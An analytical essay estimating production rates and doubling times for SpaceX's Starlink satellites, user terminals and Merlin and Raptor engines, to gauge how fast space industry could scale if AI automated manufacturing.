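# How fast rocket engines and satellites are built, and what the rates imply for scaling up space industry

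## What a production rate measures and how to turn it into a doubling time

Factories build fewer satellites, rocket engines and rocket stages than most manufactured goods, but the numbers have grown quickly. The world launched about 220 tonnes of payload into orbit in 2012 and about 2,600 tonnes in 2025, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US securities regulator before its first public sale of shares. SpaceX launched more than 80% of the 2025 total.

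Some researchers expect AI systems to become able to run factories with little human labour. Machines would then build more machines, and physical output would grow very fast (an "industrial explosion"). To estimate how long it would take factories to reach thousands of times today's output of space hardware, we need a baseline, meaning present output and its past growth, and a doubling time, meaning the time annual output takes to double. Published figures for both disagree widely, partly because of real uncertainty and partly because people use "production" for several different quantities.

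### The hardware

A satellite is a machine that works in orbit. It has solar panels, batteries, a computer, usually small thrusters, and the equipment for its job, such as antennas or cameras. The rocket that launches it has two stages. The booster, or first stage, is the large lower part, which lifts everything off the ground and through the thick air. The upper stage then carries the satellite to orbit. Each stage is mostly propellant tank, with engines at the bottom that pump fuel and oxygen into a chamber where they burn. On Falcon 9, the rocket SpaceX flies most, the booster has nine Merlin engines and the upper stage has one.

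SpaceX lands and reuses the Falcon 9 booster, so launch counts overstate how many boosters it builds. Of the 165 Falcon 9 launches that SpaceX counted in 2025, 157 used a booster that had already flown, and only eight used a new one. Counting one new booster per launch would therefore overstate booster output about twentyfold. The same method works for upper stages, which are used only once. SpaceX also recovers the fairing, the shell that shields the satellites on the way up. A wholly new Falcon 9 needs ten new engines, while a flight on a used booster needs one new engine, plus any replacements for the booster.

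As reuse improves, launch counts become a worse measure of factory output. SpaceX intends to recover both stages of Starship, the much larger rocket it is now testing. If it succeeds, even upper-stage production will no longer track launches.

### Rate, run rate, capacity, and what is in orbit

A production rate is the number of units a factory finishes and accepts per period, averaged over a stated window. A unit that fails its final test does not count. The window matters because output varies from month to month.

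A run rate is a short period's output scaled up to a year. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, took from SpaceX's filing an average of about 70 satellites a week between December 2025 and April 2026 for Starlink, the company's satellite internet network, and scaled it up to about 3,640 a year. The weekly average is a production rate measured over a long enough period, while the yearly figure is a run rate. At that pace, the factory built about 1,500 satellites in the five months, and the yearly figure assumes it will build the other 2,100 or so at the same pace. That may well be a fair assumption, but a company that scales up its best week can get a yearly figure it never reaches.

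Nameplate capacity is the output that a factory's owner designed it for or claims it can reach, even if it never has. The term comes from power stations and process plants, and OpenEI's *Definition* describes it as "intended full-load sustained output". Economists use a stricter definition, which the Federal Reserve's *Capacity and Capacity Utilization Methodology* gives as the greatest output a plant can sustain on a realistic work schedule, with normal downtime and enough inputs available. The utilization rate is actual output divided by capacity, as the Federal Reserve's *Capacity Utilization Explanatory Notes* set out. A satellite plant with a claimed capacity of 1,000 a year that delivers 300 is running at 30%, and a forecast that starts from 1,000 overstates current output more than threefold.

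Rocket payload figures need the same care. SpaceX defines payload capacity as a theoretical figure that comes from simulations. For Falcon 9 it is about 23 tonnes to low orbit if the company throws the whole rocket away. Actual missions since 2023 have averaged 13 tonnes, because the booster has to save propellant for its landing and some missions go to orbits that are harder to reach. Multiplying 165 launches by 23 tonnes would therefore overstate the mass launched.

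The number of units launched also differs from the number in orbit. Jonathan's Space Pages, the catalogue kept by the astronomer Jonathan McDowell, gives separate totals for Starlink satellites that have come down, satellites still in orbit, and satellites still working. KeepTrack's *10,168 Starlink Satellites in Orbit* (2026) lists 11,724 launched and 10,177 in orbit as of early April 2026, so more than 1,500 were no longer in orbit.

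The number of satellites in orbit can also be a misleading measure of growth in output. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 satellites every year and each lasts five years. The number in orbit doubles from 1,000 at the end of the first year to 2,000 at the end of the second, although the factory has not sped up. From the fifth year on, the number stays at 5,000, although the factory still makes 1,000 a year. Growth in output therefore has to be calculated from output per year.

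### Which sources give which figure

Company filings to a securities regulator are the best source for past output, because investors can sue over false statements and a good filing gives the period and definition behind each number. SpaceX, for instance, defines its mass to orbit as the sum of verified payload mass, excluding failed attempts. But companies choose which figures to disclose, and they mix results with expectations about future production, which deserve much less trust. SpaceX also warns readers not to give undue weight to the industry data it quotes from others or to its own market estimates.

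Launch catalogues come next, and they are probably better than filings for counting launched units, because outsiders compile them from tracking data and apply the same rules to every country. SpaceX lists McDowell's satellite count among the sources for its prospectus. A catalogue leaves out hardware still on the ground, so its count is a minimum for production and lags behind it by the time units spend in storage. Careful counts can also differ. SpaceX reported about 9,600 Starlink satellites in orbit at the end of March 2026, some 6% below KeepTrack's figure from a week or so later. The company may leave out satellites still climbing to their operating altitude, but the filing contains no explanation.

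Serial numbers can be used to estimate how many parts have been built when nobody reports the total. If a factory numbers its engines in sequence from 1, and photographers have spotted k of them at random with m as the highest number, a standard estimate of the total is m + m/k − 1. Five engines with a top number of 60 would suggest that about 71 were built. Statisticians in the Second World War estimated German tank output this way. The estimate is unreliable if the maker skips numbers, restarts them for a new version, or lets only its newest engines be photographed. The result is a cumulative total, so calculating a rate takes two dated sightings.

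Press claims rank last among the sources. They are often run rates, capacities or targets no longer labelled as such, and they are passed on by several people before they are published. Forrester (2026), in *SpaceX*, reported that the company wants to launch 10,000 rockets a year within five years, citing the head of the US aviation regulator, who was recounting what SpaceX's president had told him. The same article put the number of satellites SpaceX deployed in 2025 at about 2,500, while the company's filing lists over 3,000 for Starlink alone. Press reports are still useful for finding out that something exists, and for many producers they are the only source.

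### From two rates to a doubling time

Let N1 be the output per year in an earlier period, N2 the output per year in a later one, and t the time between them. If output doubles every T years, then in t years it doubles t/T times, so

N2 = N1 × 2^(t/T).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

T = t × ln 2 / ln(N2/N1).

If a hypothetical workshop finishes 100 engines in 2020 and 400 in 2024, then t is 4 years, N2/N1 is 4, and T = 4 × 0.693 / 1.386 = 2 years. At that rate, output doubles to 200 in 2022 and again to 400 in 2024. If output had instead grown from 100 to 150 in two years, T would be 2 × 0.693 / 0.405, or about 3.4 years. The interval t runs from the middle of one window to the middle of the other, so it is four years in the first example, even though there are five calendar years from the start of 2020 to the end of 2024.

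Over many doublings, an error in the doubling time matters more than an error in the baseline, because it changes the length of every doubling. A thousandfold increase takes almost exactly ten doublings, or 20 years at two years each. If the true baseline is only half of what the forecaster believed, the increase takes one more doubling, or 22 years in total. If the true doubling time is three years instead of two, it takes 30 years.

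The doubling time is also the harder of the two to measure, especially over short intervals. If output rises from 100 to 120 in one year, the doubling time is 3.8 years. But if the 120 could be wrong by 10% either way, the doubling time could be anything from 2.5 to 9 years. After four years of the same growth, output reaches 207, and the same 10% error gives a range of only 3.4 to 4.4 years.

The formula also gives the doubling time needed to reach a target. Going from SpaceX's 170 launches in 2025 to 10,000 a year is a 59-fold increase, or a little under six doublings. Doing this in five or six years would require launches to double every ten to twelve months. SpaceX's Falcon launches rose from 96 in 2023 to 165 in 2025, a doubling time of 2.6 years. The target could still be reachable, since a new rocket that flies several times a day would break with that trend, but launches would have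 to double roughly three times as fast.

### Units, tonnes or useful capacity

A factory's output can have three different doubling times, depending on whether it is measured in satellites, tonnes or data capacity. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 satellites in its base year, each weighing half a tonne and able to carry 0.1 terabits per second. Two years later it makes 1,500 satellites, each weighing one tonne and able to carry 0.8 terabits per second.

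| What one counts | Base year | Two years later | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 1,000 | 1,500 | 3.4 years |
| Tonnes | 500 | 1,500 | 1.3 years |
| Data capacity (terabits per second) | 100 | 1,200 | 7 months |

Real satellites have moved in this direction. Starlink reported adding more than 270 terabits per second of capacity to its network in 2025, or roughly 0.09 terabits per second for each of the year's 3,000 or so satellites. SpaceX has designed its next version, V3, to carry one terabit per second. If the design works, the factory could build half as many satellites and still add capacity about five times as fast.

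Starlink's share of active satellites also depends on whether we measure by number or by mass. In the edition of Jonathan's Space Pages' *Satellite statistics* (2026) dated 26 November, Starlinks make up about 65% of active satellites but 54% of their tonnage, because the average Starlink weighs a little over half a tonne and many other satellites weigh far more.

Tonnes are usually the best measure of how fast an industry could expand, because the metal, energy and launches it needs all scale roughly with mass. The number of units built is a better measure of assembly work, which is what robots would take over. Capacity measures what the network can do for customers, but much of its growth comes from better electronics and antennas, so treating it as factory growth greatly overstates how fast the factories are expanding. Tonnage can also mislead, because making a satellite lighter without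 making it worse is an improvement but lowers the tonnage.

### Why a factory's first year does not carry forward

Most new production lines start close to zero and climb to their planned capacity. During this ramp, output can double every few months. Here is a hypothetical factory with a planned capacity of 1,000 units a year.

| Year | Units finished | Doubling time since the year before |
|---|---|---|
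| 1 | 10 | |
| 2 | 100 | 3.6 months |
| 3 | 500 | 5 months |
| 4 | 900 | 14 months |
| 5 | 1,000 | 6.6 years |
| 6 | 1,000 | no growth |

Extending the doubling time from the first two years to year 6 gives a forecast of a million units. But the early growth came from workers learning the job and from putting idle machines to use, and both of those gains run out. After that, more output requires another line, with its own building, tools and suppliers, and how fast a company fills one line doesn't show how fast it can add more.

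Amazon's satellite business shows the size of the effect. An Amazon vice president said in May 2026 that its factory near Seattle could make "tens of satellites a week", up from one a month just over a year earlier, as GeekWire reported. If "tens" means twenty, output rose nearly ninetyfold and doubled about every two months. Two more years at that speed would bring the factory to almost four million satellites a year, which nobody expects. (The statement was also about what the factory can make, so it is closer to a capacity than to a production rate.)

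Growth can also slow on production lines that are past their ramp-up. SpaceX's mass to orbit rose from 1,210 tonnes in 2023 to 1,699 in 2024 and 2,213 in 2025. The implied doubling time was 2.0 years for 2023 to 2024, 2.6 years for 2024 to 2025, and 3.3 years between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026. Some of this slowdown is probably the company's choice, as it expects to fly Falcon 9 less while it moves to Starship. World mass to orbit from 2012 to 2025 gives a doubling time of 3.6 years. None of these is the true doubling time, so a projection should use a range of them.

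### The order of work

An estimate of how fast space industry could grow starts with present output. Starlink is the best-documented case, followed by SpaceX's engines, for which the evidence is thinner. The next step is to find the part that currently limits the rest, which for launches may be upper stages. Those figures are needed before testing the capacities that Chinese satellite factories claim and interpreting the output of smaller makers. Past missile and rocket programmes then provide a check on how fast such production lines can grow, and cars and aircraft show what much larger volumes look like. The estimate must also allow for production ramps that fail or run late, and for possible shortages of parts and materials. Methods for modelling growth after AI automates industry come last because each one multiplies the baseline.

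## Measuring how many Starlink satellites are built

In its filing, SpaceX reports an average of 70 Starlink satellites a week from its factory in Redmond, a suburb of Seattle. Few spacecraft production rates are as well supported. Older figures are less reliable because most come from outside analysts or from company statements about what the factory could make, and some are too high when compared with the number of satellites SpaceX launched.

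### The published figures

SpaceX launched its first 60 Starlink satellites in May 2019 and another 60 that November. In 2020 it said it could make 120 a month, a figure PCMag repeated when it covered a video of the Redmond factory that SpaceX released in August 2025. By then the company was building 70 a week. Quilty Space, a satellite research firm, estimated that SpaceX built 2,880 satellites in 2024 and was building more than 4,000 a year, or about 340 a month, by spring 2026, as Forrester (2026) reported in *Analyst*.

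| Period | Figure | What it counts | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 120 | launches | 120 |
| 2020 | 120 a month | what SpaceX said it could make | 1,440 |
| 2020–2024 | about 7,650 | launches, partly estimated (see below) | 1,500 |
| 2024 | 2,880 | Quilty's estimate of output | 2,880 |
| August 2025 | 70 a week | rate in a company video | 3,640 |
| 2025 | about 3,100 | launches | 3,100 |
| December 2025–April 2026 | about 70 a week | average output at Redmond | 3,640 |
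| April 2026 | about 340 a month | Quilty's estimate of output | 4,080 |
| April–September 2026 | about 1,500 | increase in satellites in orbit | 3,000 |

The launch counts don't fit the smooth growth suggested by the production claims, in which output doubles between 2020 and 2024 and then rises by about another quarter.

### What the launch counts allow

KeepTrack's tally of 11,724 Starlinks launched by early April 2026 can be used as a check. SpaceX said it launched about 3,100 satellites in 2025, and it launched 120 in 2019. If it launched 60 to 70 a week in the first quarter of 2026, that adds roughly 850. Subtracting these from the tally leaves about 7,650 for the five years from 2020 to 2024, or about 1,500 a year.

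If the factory had built 1,440 satellites in 2020 and 2,880 in 2024, with steady growth in between, it would have built about 10,500 over the five years, some 2,800 more than SpaceX launched. SpaceX had little reason to store that many satellites, since they earn nothing on the ground and each new version makes the stock obsolete. So at least one of the two figures is probably not a year's actual output. The 2020 figure was explicitly for how many satellites the company could make. Quilty's 2,880 is exactly twelve times 240, so it may be a single month's rate multiplied by twelve.

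The tonnage SpaceX launched also suggests that it launched fewer than 2,880 Starlinks in 2024. It launched 1,699 tonnes that year, including its customers' payloads. Even at 575 kg each, the weight of the lightest recent version, 2,880 satellites would weigh 1,656 tonnes, leaving only 43 tonnes for the astronauts, cargo and customers' satellites SpaceX also carried. If Starlinks made up about 80% of the tonnage, as they did in 2025, SpaceX launched roughly 1,700 to 2,400 of them in 2024, depending on how many were of a heavier version.

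The production and launch figures are much closer for 2025. A factory that reached 70 satellites a week by August and built fewer before then would have finished somewhat over 3,000 that year, and SpaceX launched about 3,100. The launch record therefore suggests that production stayed near 1,500 to 2,000 satellites a year for a long time and then jumped in 2025, which differs from the history in the production claims.

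### Why Quilty's figure is higher than the filing's

Seventy satellites a week is 303 a month, and Quilty's figure of 340 is 12% higher. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, since even 72 a week is only 312 a month.

The figures may differ partly because they cover different buildings. SpaceX's average covers the Redmond facility alone. The company's progress report for 2025 put satellite production capacity at 70 a week for Redmond and neighbouring Woodinville together, according to Alta Grove's *Starlink*, which carries an article by the trade journalist Peter de Selding. If a second site finishes satellites that the filing leaves out, Quilty could be right about the total. Quilty may also have counted Starshield, a version of Starlink that SpaceX builds for military and intelligence customers, or extrapolated from a busy month, whereas the filing's figure of five is an average. Forrester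 gives no method for the estimate, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

SpaceX's figure is the better starting point because it comes from a legal filing and covers a stated period. A baseline 12% higher would be ahead by about a sixth of a doubling, so if output doubles every four years, projected output would reach any given level only about eight months sooner.

Mixing the two sources causes a larger error in the doubling time. It is 3.6 years from Quilty's 2,880 in 2024 to Quilty's 4,080 in April 2026, but 4.8 years from Quilty's 2,880 to the filing's 3,640.

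### Why the rate stopped rising

SpaceX reported 70 satellites a week in August 2025, gave 70 a week as its capacity at the end of the year, and averaged about 70 a week from December to April. The last figure is an average over a stated period, so the company wasn't simply repeating an old number. Output matched capacity for those five months, most likely because the line was full and SpaceX chose not to add another.

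It had reasons not to. The much larger V3 was about to replace the V2 Mini satellites it was building, so money spent on a second V2 Mini line would have paid off for only a short time. Launches also limited how many satellites it could use. SpaceX launched 113 rockets and 1,517 tonnes in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Первый коммерческий старт Starship, 113 запусков ракет, 11 100 спутников* (2026), a Russian news report on its third-quarter results. At 70 V2 Minis a week, the factory would have built 2,730 satellites in those 39 weeks, weighing about 1,570 tonnes, slightly more than everything SpaceX launched. So either unlaunched satellites accumulated or the factory slowed down after April.

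Two estimates put Starlink launches below 70 a week, but they differ on how far below. SpaceX launched about 50 a week in 2026 if its other cargo took the same tonnage per month as in 2025. But Keith (2026) reported in *Starlink Reaches 13.6 Million Subscribers Globally as SpaceX Revenue Jumps 161%* that the number in orbit rose from about 9,600 at the end of March to about 11,100 after the third quarter. That is an increase of 58 a week, before adding back the satellites SpaceX retired in those months. The estimates may differ because SpaceX counted some satellites in October that it had left out in March.

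A flat rate also limits the size of the network. SpaceX estimates that its satellites last three to five years, so a factory making 3,640 a year can sustain a network of between 10,900 and 18,200. PCMag noted that the company hopes to operate close to 30,000, subject to approval from the US communications regulator. Maintaining that many would take 6,000 to 10,000 new satellites a year, or satellites that last longer.

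SpaceX launched the first 26 Starlink V3 satellites on Starship in the third quarter of 2026. According to CircleID's *SpaceX Deploys First 26 Starlink V3 Satellites on Starship*, the promised gain in capacity depends on the satellites completing their checks in orbit and entering service. The launch shows that SpaceX has built at least 26 V3s, which is far too few to estimate a production rate. Satellite counts will also be misleading during the changeover to V3, because 25 V3s take about as much material as 70 V2 Minis.

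### Does a V2 Mini weigh 575 kg?

To calculate growth in tonnes we need the mass of each version, but sources disagree about the mass of the current V2 Mini. The progress report gave a figure of 575 kg. De Selding, in *Starlink*, described the V2 Minis of 2025 as weighing "575 kg less than the previous version", while others read 575 kg as the weight of the satellite.

Launch records show that SpaceX did not cut 575 kg from each V2 Mini. The first ones are usually quoted at roughly 740 to 800 kg, so the new ones would weigh 165 to 225 kg, less than the 260 kg satellites of 2020, which carried a small fraction of the data. The 3,100 satellites of 2025 would then have weighed at most 700 tonnes. SpaceX launched 2,213 tonnes that year, and Starlink counted more than 120 Falcon 9 flights dedicated to its own satellites. The other 1,500 tonnes would have had to fly on the remaining 45 or so flights,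 at about 34 tonnes each, but a Falcon 9 can lift at most 23 tonnes.

If 575 kg is the satellite's mass, the figures are consistent. The year's Starlinks weigh about 1,780 tonnes, or 80% of SpaceX's total. Each dedicated flight carries about 26 satellites weighing 15 tonnes in total, and the other flights average a little under 10 tonnes. De Selding or his source most likely misread a statement of the satellite's weight.

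### Three doubling times

We can also estimate how much data each version carries. SpaceX said in 2019 that a launch of 60 satellites would add about one terabit per second, or 17 gigabits per second (Gbps) each. *Starlink V3 satellites* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a forum copy of an X post, gives 96 Gbps for V2 and 1,024 for V3. The source is weak, but other evidence supports it. The progress report put V3's downlink (the data a satellite sends down to users) at ten times V2's, and SpaceX estimates that its 26 V3 satellites added about ten times as much capacity as a Falcon 9 load of the older kind. At 96 Gbps each, it would take about 2,800 satellites to provide the 270 terabits per second that SpaceX added in 2025. The other 300 or so are probably the dedicated satellites it builds to connect directly to mobile phones.

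SpaceX designed Starship to carry 100 tonnes and expects it to launch up to 60 V3 satellites at a time, so each satellite should weigh no more than about 1.7 tonnes.

| Version | Mass (kg) | Downlink (Gbps) | Downlink per tonne (Gbps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 (2020) | 260 | 17 | 65 |
| V2 Mini (2025 on) | 575 | 96 | 170 |
| V3 (2026 on) | up to 1,700 | 1,000 | about 600 |

The doubling times come from the formula in the previous section, using 5.5 years as the time from the 2020 statement (made around August) to the middle of the period the filing covers.

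| Measure of yearly output | 2020 | Early 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 1,440 | 3,640 | 4.1 years |
| Tonnes | 370 | 2,090 | 2.2 years |
| Downlink (terabits per second) | 24 | 350 | 1.4 years |

The 2020 figures are the least reliable part of all three rows, because they rest on what SpaceX said it could make. If the factory actually finished 1,000 satellites that year, the doubling time is about three years in satellites and 1.8 years in tonnes. Launch data, which don't depend on the company's claims about production, give a similar result. The number of satellites launched rose from an average of 1,500 a year in 2020–2024 to 3,100 in 2025, which implies a doubling time of a little under three years. Three to four years is a fair range for the doubling time in satellites.

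Starlink tonnage has doubled about every two years. SpaceX's total launched mass grew at nearly the same rate, with a doubling time of 2.3 years between 2023 and 2025. But only about half of the growth in Starlink tonnage came from building more satellites. The rest came from making each one heavier, since a V2 Mini has more than twice the mass of a V1. Extending the two-year doubling time into the future therefore assumes that satellites will keep getting heavier as well as more numerous. V3 will be another large increase in mass, but it is less clear that many more will follow, because the rocket limits how heavy satellites can be.

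Growth in tonnes has also paused. The total for the first nine months of 2026 was 1,517 tonnes. At that pace, the full year would reach about 2,020 tonnes, 9% below 2025. The pause may well be temporary, as it falls in the transition between two rockets and two generations of satellite, and it could end quickly if Starship flies often. But it is a reason not to treat 2.2 years as the current rate of growth.

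SpaceX aims eventually to launch a million tonnes a year of satellites carrying AI computers, which would supply 100 gigawatts of computing. That is about 480 times the tonnage of the Redmond line at full rate, or nearly nine doublings, which would take about 20 years at 2.2 years per doubling, or 36 years at four. SpaceX also describes a smaller business of about 10 gigawatts a year, which would need about 100,000 tonnes, or a little over five and a half doublings.

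### The Redmond line

SpaceX says its Redmond plant makes the satellite's body (called the bus), propulsion, solar arrays, phased-array antennas and the lasers that pass data between satellites. Phased-array antennas are flat panels that steer a radio beam electronically, with no moving dish. The company describes its production lines as automotive in style and says it depends little on outside suppliers. It also designs some of its own chips.

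Because SpaceX makes so many of the parts in-house, building 70 satellites a week depends on several other production lines. Each V2 Mini has three lasers, according to Alta Grove, so the plant must finish 210 laser units a week, or almost 11,000 a year. A shortage of lasers, thrusters or antennas would stop satellites from leaving the building, and doubling satellite output would require doubling the output of all these lines.

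It is harder to establish how SpaceX tests finished satellites, because its description of the Redmond plant covers the parts and the production rate but not acceptance tests. Some of the checking clearly happens in orbit, as with the first V3s. Michael Nicolls, a vice president for Starlink engineering, said at the start of 2026 that only two satellites in a constellation of 9,000 had failed. He probably meant satellites that SpaceX lost control of, since the company also retires others early, before faults make them dangerous. Either way, few of the 70 satellites counted each week seem to be defective.

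SpaceX redesigned the Starlink satellite several times while production rose. It added laser links to the V1, gave the V2 Mini bigger antennas and solar arrays, and in 2025 introduced a lighter V2 Mini so that more satellites fit on each rocket. From early 2024 on, it also built about 650 satellites that connect to mobile phones. Each change required new parts and tooling, so the growth in units probably understates how much the factory improved.

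SpaceX reported that the manufacturing cost of each gigabit per second of downlink fell about threefold from V1 to V2 Mini, and it expects a ninefold fall from V1 to V3. For estimates of industrial growth, it matters that most of the savings came from better design, with each kilogram of satellite carrying more data. A V2 Mini carries almost six times the data of a V1 at a third of the cost per gigabit, so it costs nearly twice as much to build. It also weighs 2.2 times as much, so its cost per kilogram has fallen by only about 15%. For V3, the same calculation gives no fall. My inputs are rough, and a slightly higher capacity for V1 would give a fall of 30% for the V2 Mini, but the general result is fairly robust.

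SpaceX also doesn't disclose how many of its 22,000 employees work at Redmond, as GeekWire pointed out. Without that number we can't say how much labour goes into a satellite, which we would need to know to estimate the effect of robots. If the plant had 2,000 workers, for example, it would finish fewer than two satellites per worker per year.

### Bastrop and the user terminals

SpaceX has raised output much faster at another factory, in Bastrop, Texas, which makes Starlink kits (the antenna and equipment that a customer installs at home). The plant opened in 2023 and went from nothing to more than 70,000 kits a week in less than two years, with over 1,000 workers, according to Dossett (2025), *Watch how SpaceX makes 15,000 Starlink satellite internet kits a day (video)*. By the end of 2025 the company was making 170,000 a week.

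The 170,000 terminals may not all have come from Bastrop. Alta Grove links the figure to the Bastrop expansion, but Mediasat's *У 2026 році SpaceX вдвічі збільшить випуск супутникових терміналів Starlink* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on PCMag, attributes it to three plants together and gives Bastrop 105,000. The 105,000 figure appears to be 15,000 a day multiplied by seven. That daily rate dates from early 2025, and it matches "over 70,000 a week" only if the factory worked five days a week. So 105,000 is probably too high for early 2025 and possibly too low for the end of the year. If the 70,000 and 170,000 figures both cover only Bastrop, output more than doubled in about eight months, while satellite production levelled off.

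SpaceX could do this because a terminal is a consumer product. The Bastrop plant takes in plastic pellets and aluminium, moulds the casings and makes the circuit boards by methods the electronics industry has used for decades. SpaceX had also made terminals at Hawthorne, California, before it scaled up production in Bastrop. If a kit fails, the company can post the customer another, but nobody can replace a part on a satellite at 550 km. A satellite therefore has to work for years in a vacuum, through radiation and constant temperature swings, and its makers have to test for those conditions before it leaves the factory.

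Demand for terminals also differs from demand for satellites. Keith reported that Starlink added 1.6 million subscribers in the third quarter of 2026, and each new household needs a kit. That is about 123,000 kits a week before any replacements, so SpaceX could sell most of what Bastrop made immediately. One satellite serves a great many households. Each satellite must also be launched, so ten times as many satellites of the same size need roughly ten times the launch capacity, whereas ten times as many terminals need more trucks.

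If a kit weighs about 3 kg, 170,000 kits a week come to roughly 26,000 tonnes a year, twelve times the tonnage of satellites that Redmond makes at full rate. Handling thousands of tonnes of material a year is therefore not the difficult part of making satellites. Bastrop shows how fast SpaceX can fill a building with automated equipment when the design is settled and customers are waiting. Its eight-month doubling time is best treated as a limit that satellite production is unlikely to reach with present methods.

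SpaceX intends to combine the two kinds of factory. It expects to more than double the size of the Bastrop plant in 2026 and to add production of solar cells, ground antennas and AI computing satellites. It hopes to launch the first of these satellites as early as 2028.

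## Estimating how many Merlin and Raptor engines are built

SpaceX's filing gives a weekly rate for satellites, but the company seldom publishes one for engines. Most reported engine rates come from remarks by executives and NASA officials, and some of these rates are goals or were reached only in a good month. Outsiders can check them against engine serial numbers, test firings, and the number of engines that launches must have used. The launch record gives a fairly good estimate for Merlin, the Falcon 9 engine. The estimate for Raptor, the Starship engine, is much rougher because the best evidence is a handful of serial numbers.

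### How outsiders can count engines

SpaceX test-fires nearly every Merlin and Raptor at McGregor, Texas, before it flies. NASASpaceflight, a news site independent of NASA, films the facility around the clock, and its *Mystery Raptors spotted arriving at McGregor* (2025) calls the stream a window into SpaceX's engine production. Viewers can count firings and sometimes read the serial number on a passing engine.

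The number of firings is a poor guide to the number of engines built, because SpaceX fires each engine many times. By December 2017 it had built 400 of the Merlin 1D, the version it still flies. International Business Times reported that Merlin 1Ds had fired more than 6,000 times, about 440 of them in orbital launches. That is roughly 14 ground firings for every engine built. Raptors are also fired repeatedly. Alcantarilla Romera, in *Raptor 3 testing ramps up at SpaceX McGregor*, reported 24 Raptor firings in one week of August 2025. That week SpaceX also lit a single engine 13 times in a row to practise restarting it.

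Counting launched engines gives a firmer number, but launches lag behind production, as they do for satellites. When SpaceX finished its 100th Merlin 1D in October 2014, it had launched only 80 Merlins, according to Via Satellite's *SpaceX Finishes 100th Merlin 1D Engine* (2014). The rest were presumably in testing, in storage or on rockets waiting to fly.

### Merlin rates in the 2010s

In October 2014 SpaceX was building four Merlins a week, or 208 a year, and expected to reach five a week by the end of the year. But it took until December 2017 to get from the 100th engine to the 400th, a little over three years, which is about 95 engines a year. If those milestones leave out upper-stage engines, the true figure is perhaps 105. Either way, the factory averaged about half the rate SpaceX gave in 2014.

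SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2016 that the company was making six to eight Falcon boosters a year and would reach 30 a year by the end of 2016, according to Physics Today's *SpaceX to increase rocket production and launches* (2016). Thirty boosters need 270 engines. SpaceX fell short of that rate, probably in part because accidents in flight in 2015 and on the launch pad in 2016 each stopped Falcon 9 launches for months. It began reusing boosters in 2017 and then no longer needed 30 new ones a year.

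In May 2018 Shotwell told CNBC that the factory in Hawthorne, California, could nominally build one Merlin a day and two boosters a month, according to Teslarati, a news site that covers Elon Musk's companies. SpaceX seems to have used little of that capacity. Boosters B1047 to B1049 were new in mid-2018, and the newest booster that NASASpaceflight (2025) listed for the second quarter of 2025 was B1095. If SpaceX skipped no numbers, it built about 48 boosters in seven years, or seven a year, compared with the 24 a year Shotwell had described. At nine engines each, seven boosters a year need only 63 engines.

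### How many Merlins the 2025 launches needed

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a later version of the filing cited earlier, gives the launch counts needed to estimate Merlin production in 2025 and in early 2026. Each new booster needs nine engines, and every launch needs one more for the upper stage.

| | 2025 (Falcon 9) | First quarter of 2026 (all Falcons) |
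|---|---|---|
| Launches | 165 | 40 |
| Launches on a new booster | 8 | 1 |
| New booster engines | 72 | 9 |
| New upper-stage engines | 165 | 40 |
| **New engines needed** | **237** | **49** |
| Engines needed without reuse | 1,650 | 400 |

SpaceX therefore needed about 237 new Merlins in 2025, or four to five a week. By NASASpaceflight's count, three of the eight new boosters first flew in the second quarter, so the annual figure looks reasonable.

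The count of 237 engines is close to a minimum for 2025 production. It could be slightly too high if SpaceX used engines built before 2025, but it leaves out test engines, rejects and, probably the largest omission, replacements for worn engines on used boosters. Used boosters made 157 flights with nine engines each, or about 1,400 engine flights. If SpaceX replaced one engine for every 20 engine flights, it needed about 70 more, which brings the total to a little over 300. I would use a range of 240 to 310.

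That is less than the one engine a day that Shotwell gave as the factory's capacity in 2018, although SpaceX launched about eight times as often in 2025 as in 2018. Without reuse, the 2025 launches would have needed seven times as many engines. In the first quarter of 2026, the number of engines needed dropped to about 200 a year, because SpaceX flew only one new booster.

Falcon launches rose from about ten a year between late 2014 and 2017 to 165 in 2025, a doubling time of a little over two years. Over the same period, Merlin output rose from about 100 a year to at least 237, a doubling time of seven or eight years. Assuming that engine output grew as fast as launches would therefore have overestimated the engine factory's growth several times over. Nor did slow growth in engine output mean that SpaceX was struggling to expand. Upper stages now take about 70% of new Merlins, so recovering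 them too is the only remaining way to greatly reduce the number of new engines needed.

### Raptor's first three years

Merlin burns kerosene and Raptor burns methane. SpaceX flew Raptor 1 on early prototypes, Raptor 2 on the first eleven full Starship test flights, and Raptor 3 starting with the twelfth, in May 2026.

SpaceX finished its 100th Raptor in July 2021. Musk wrote that month that the company would soon start building a second engine factory at McGregor for "volume production" of Raptor 2, while the California factory made vacuum engines (which have a large nozzle for use in space) and experimental designs. Tesla Oracle's *SpaceX celebrates the build of its 100th Starship Raptor engine* (2021) reported that volume production meant two to four engines a day, which would be 730 to 1,460 a year. By Musk's account in Teslarati, the actual rate in 2021 was almost one every 48 hours,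 or about 180 a year.

Late that November, Musk told employees in an email, which news outlets soon published, that Raptor production was in a crisis. He said it was worse than it had seemed a few weeks earlier, before some senior managers left, and that SpaceX risked bankruptcy unless Starship flew at least once every two weeks in 2022. Flying 26 Starships a year with 39 engines each, and recovering none, takes just over 1,000 engines, or 2.8 a day. That is in the middle of the range Musk had set in July and more than five times the rate he claimed for 2021. Musk gave no output figure in the email, so the problem may have been too few engines, too many that failed their tests, or engines that cost too much.

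SpaceX avoided bankruptcy even though Starship did not fly in 2022. The company later launched V2 Mini satellites on Falcon 9 instead. Musk may have exaggerated the danger to make people work harder. But one engine every two days was far below what the company's own plan required, though it sounded impressive in the press.

### Did SpaceX keep building one Raptor a day?

Raptor output improved in 2022. Wccftech's *SpaceX Has Built Nearly 400 Starship Raptor Rocket Engines* reports that Mark Kirasich, a senior NASA official, told a meeting of the agency's advisory council that SpaceX had doubled its rate to about one engine a day. NASA was paying SpaceX to develop a lunar version of Starship, so Kirasich was probably well informed. The article also says SpaceX had built nearly 400 engines before Starship's first full test flight, in April 2023.

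The company built an average of about 170 engines a year if its total rose from 100 in July 2021 to nearly 400 just before the flight, or about 210 a year if it reached nearly 400 at the end of 2022. It therefore probably built one a day for only a few good months.

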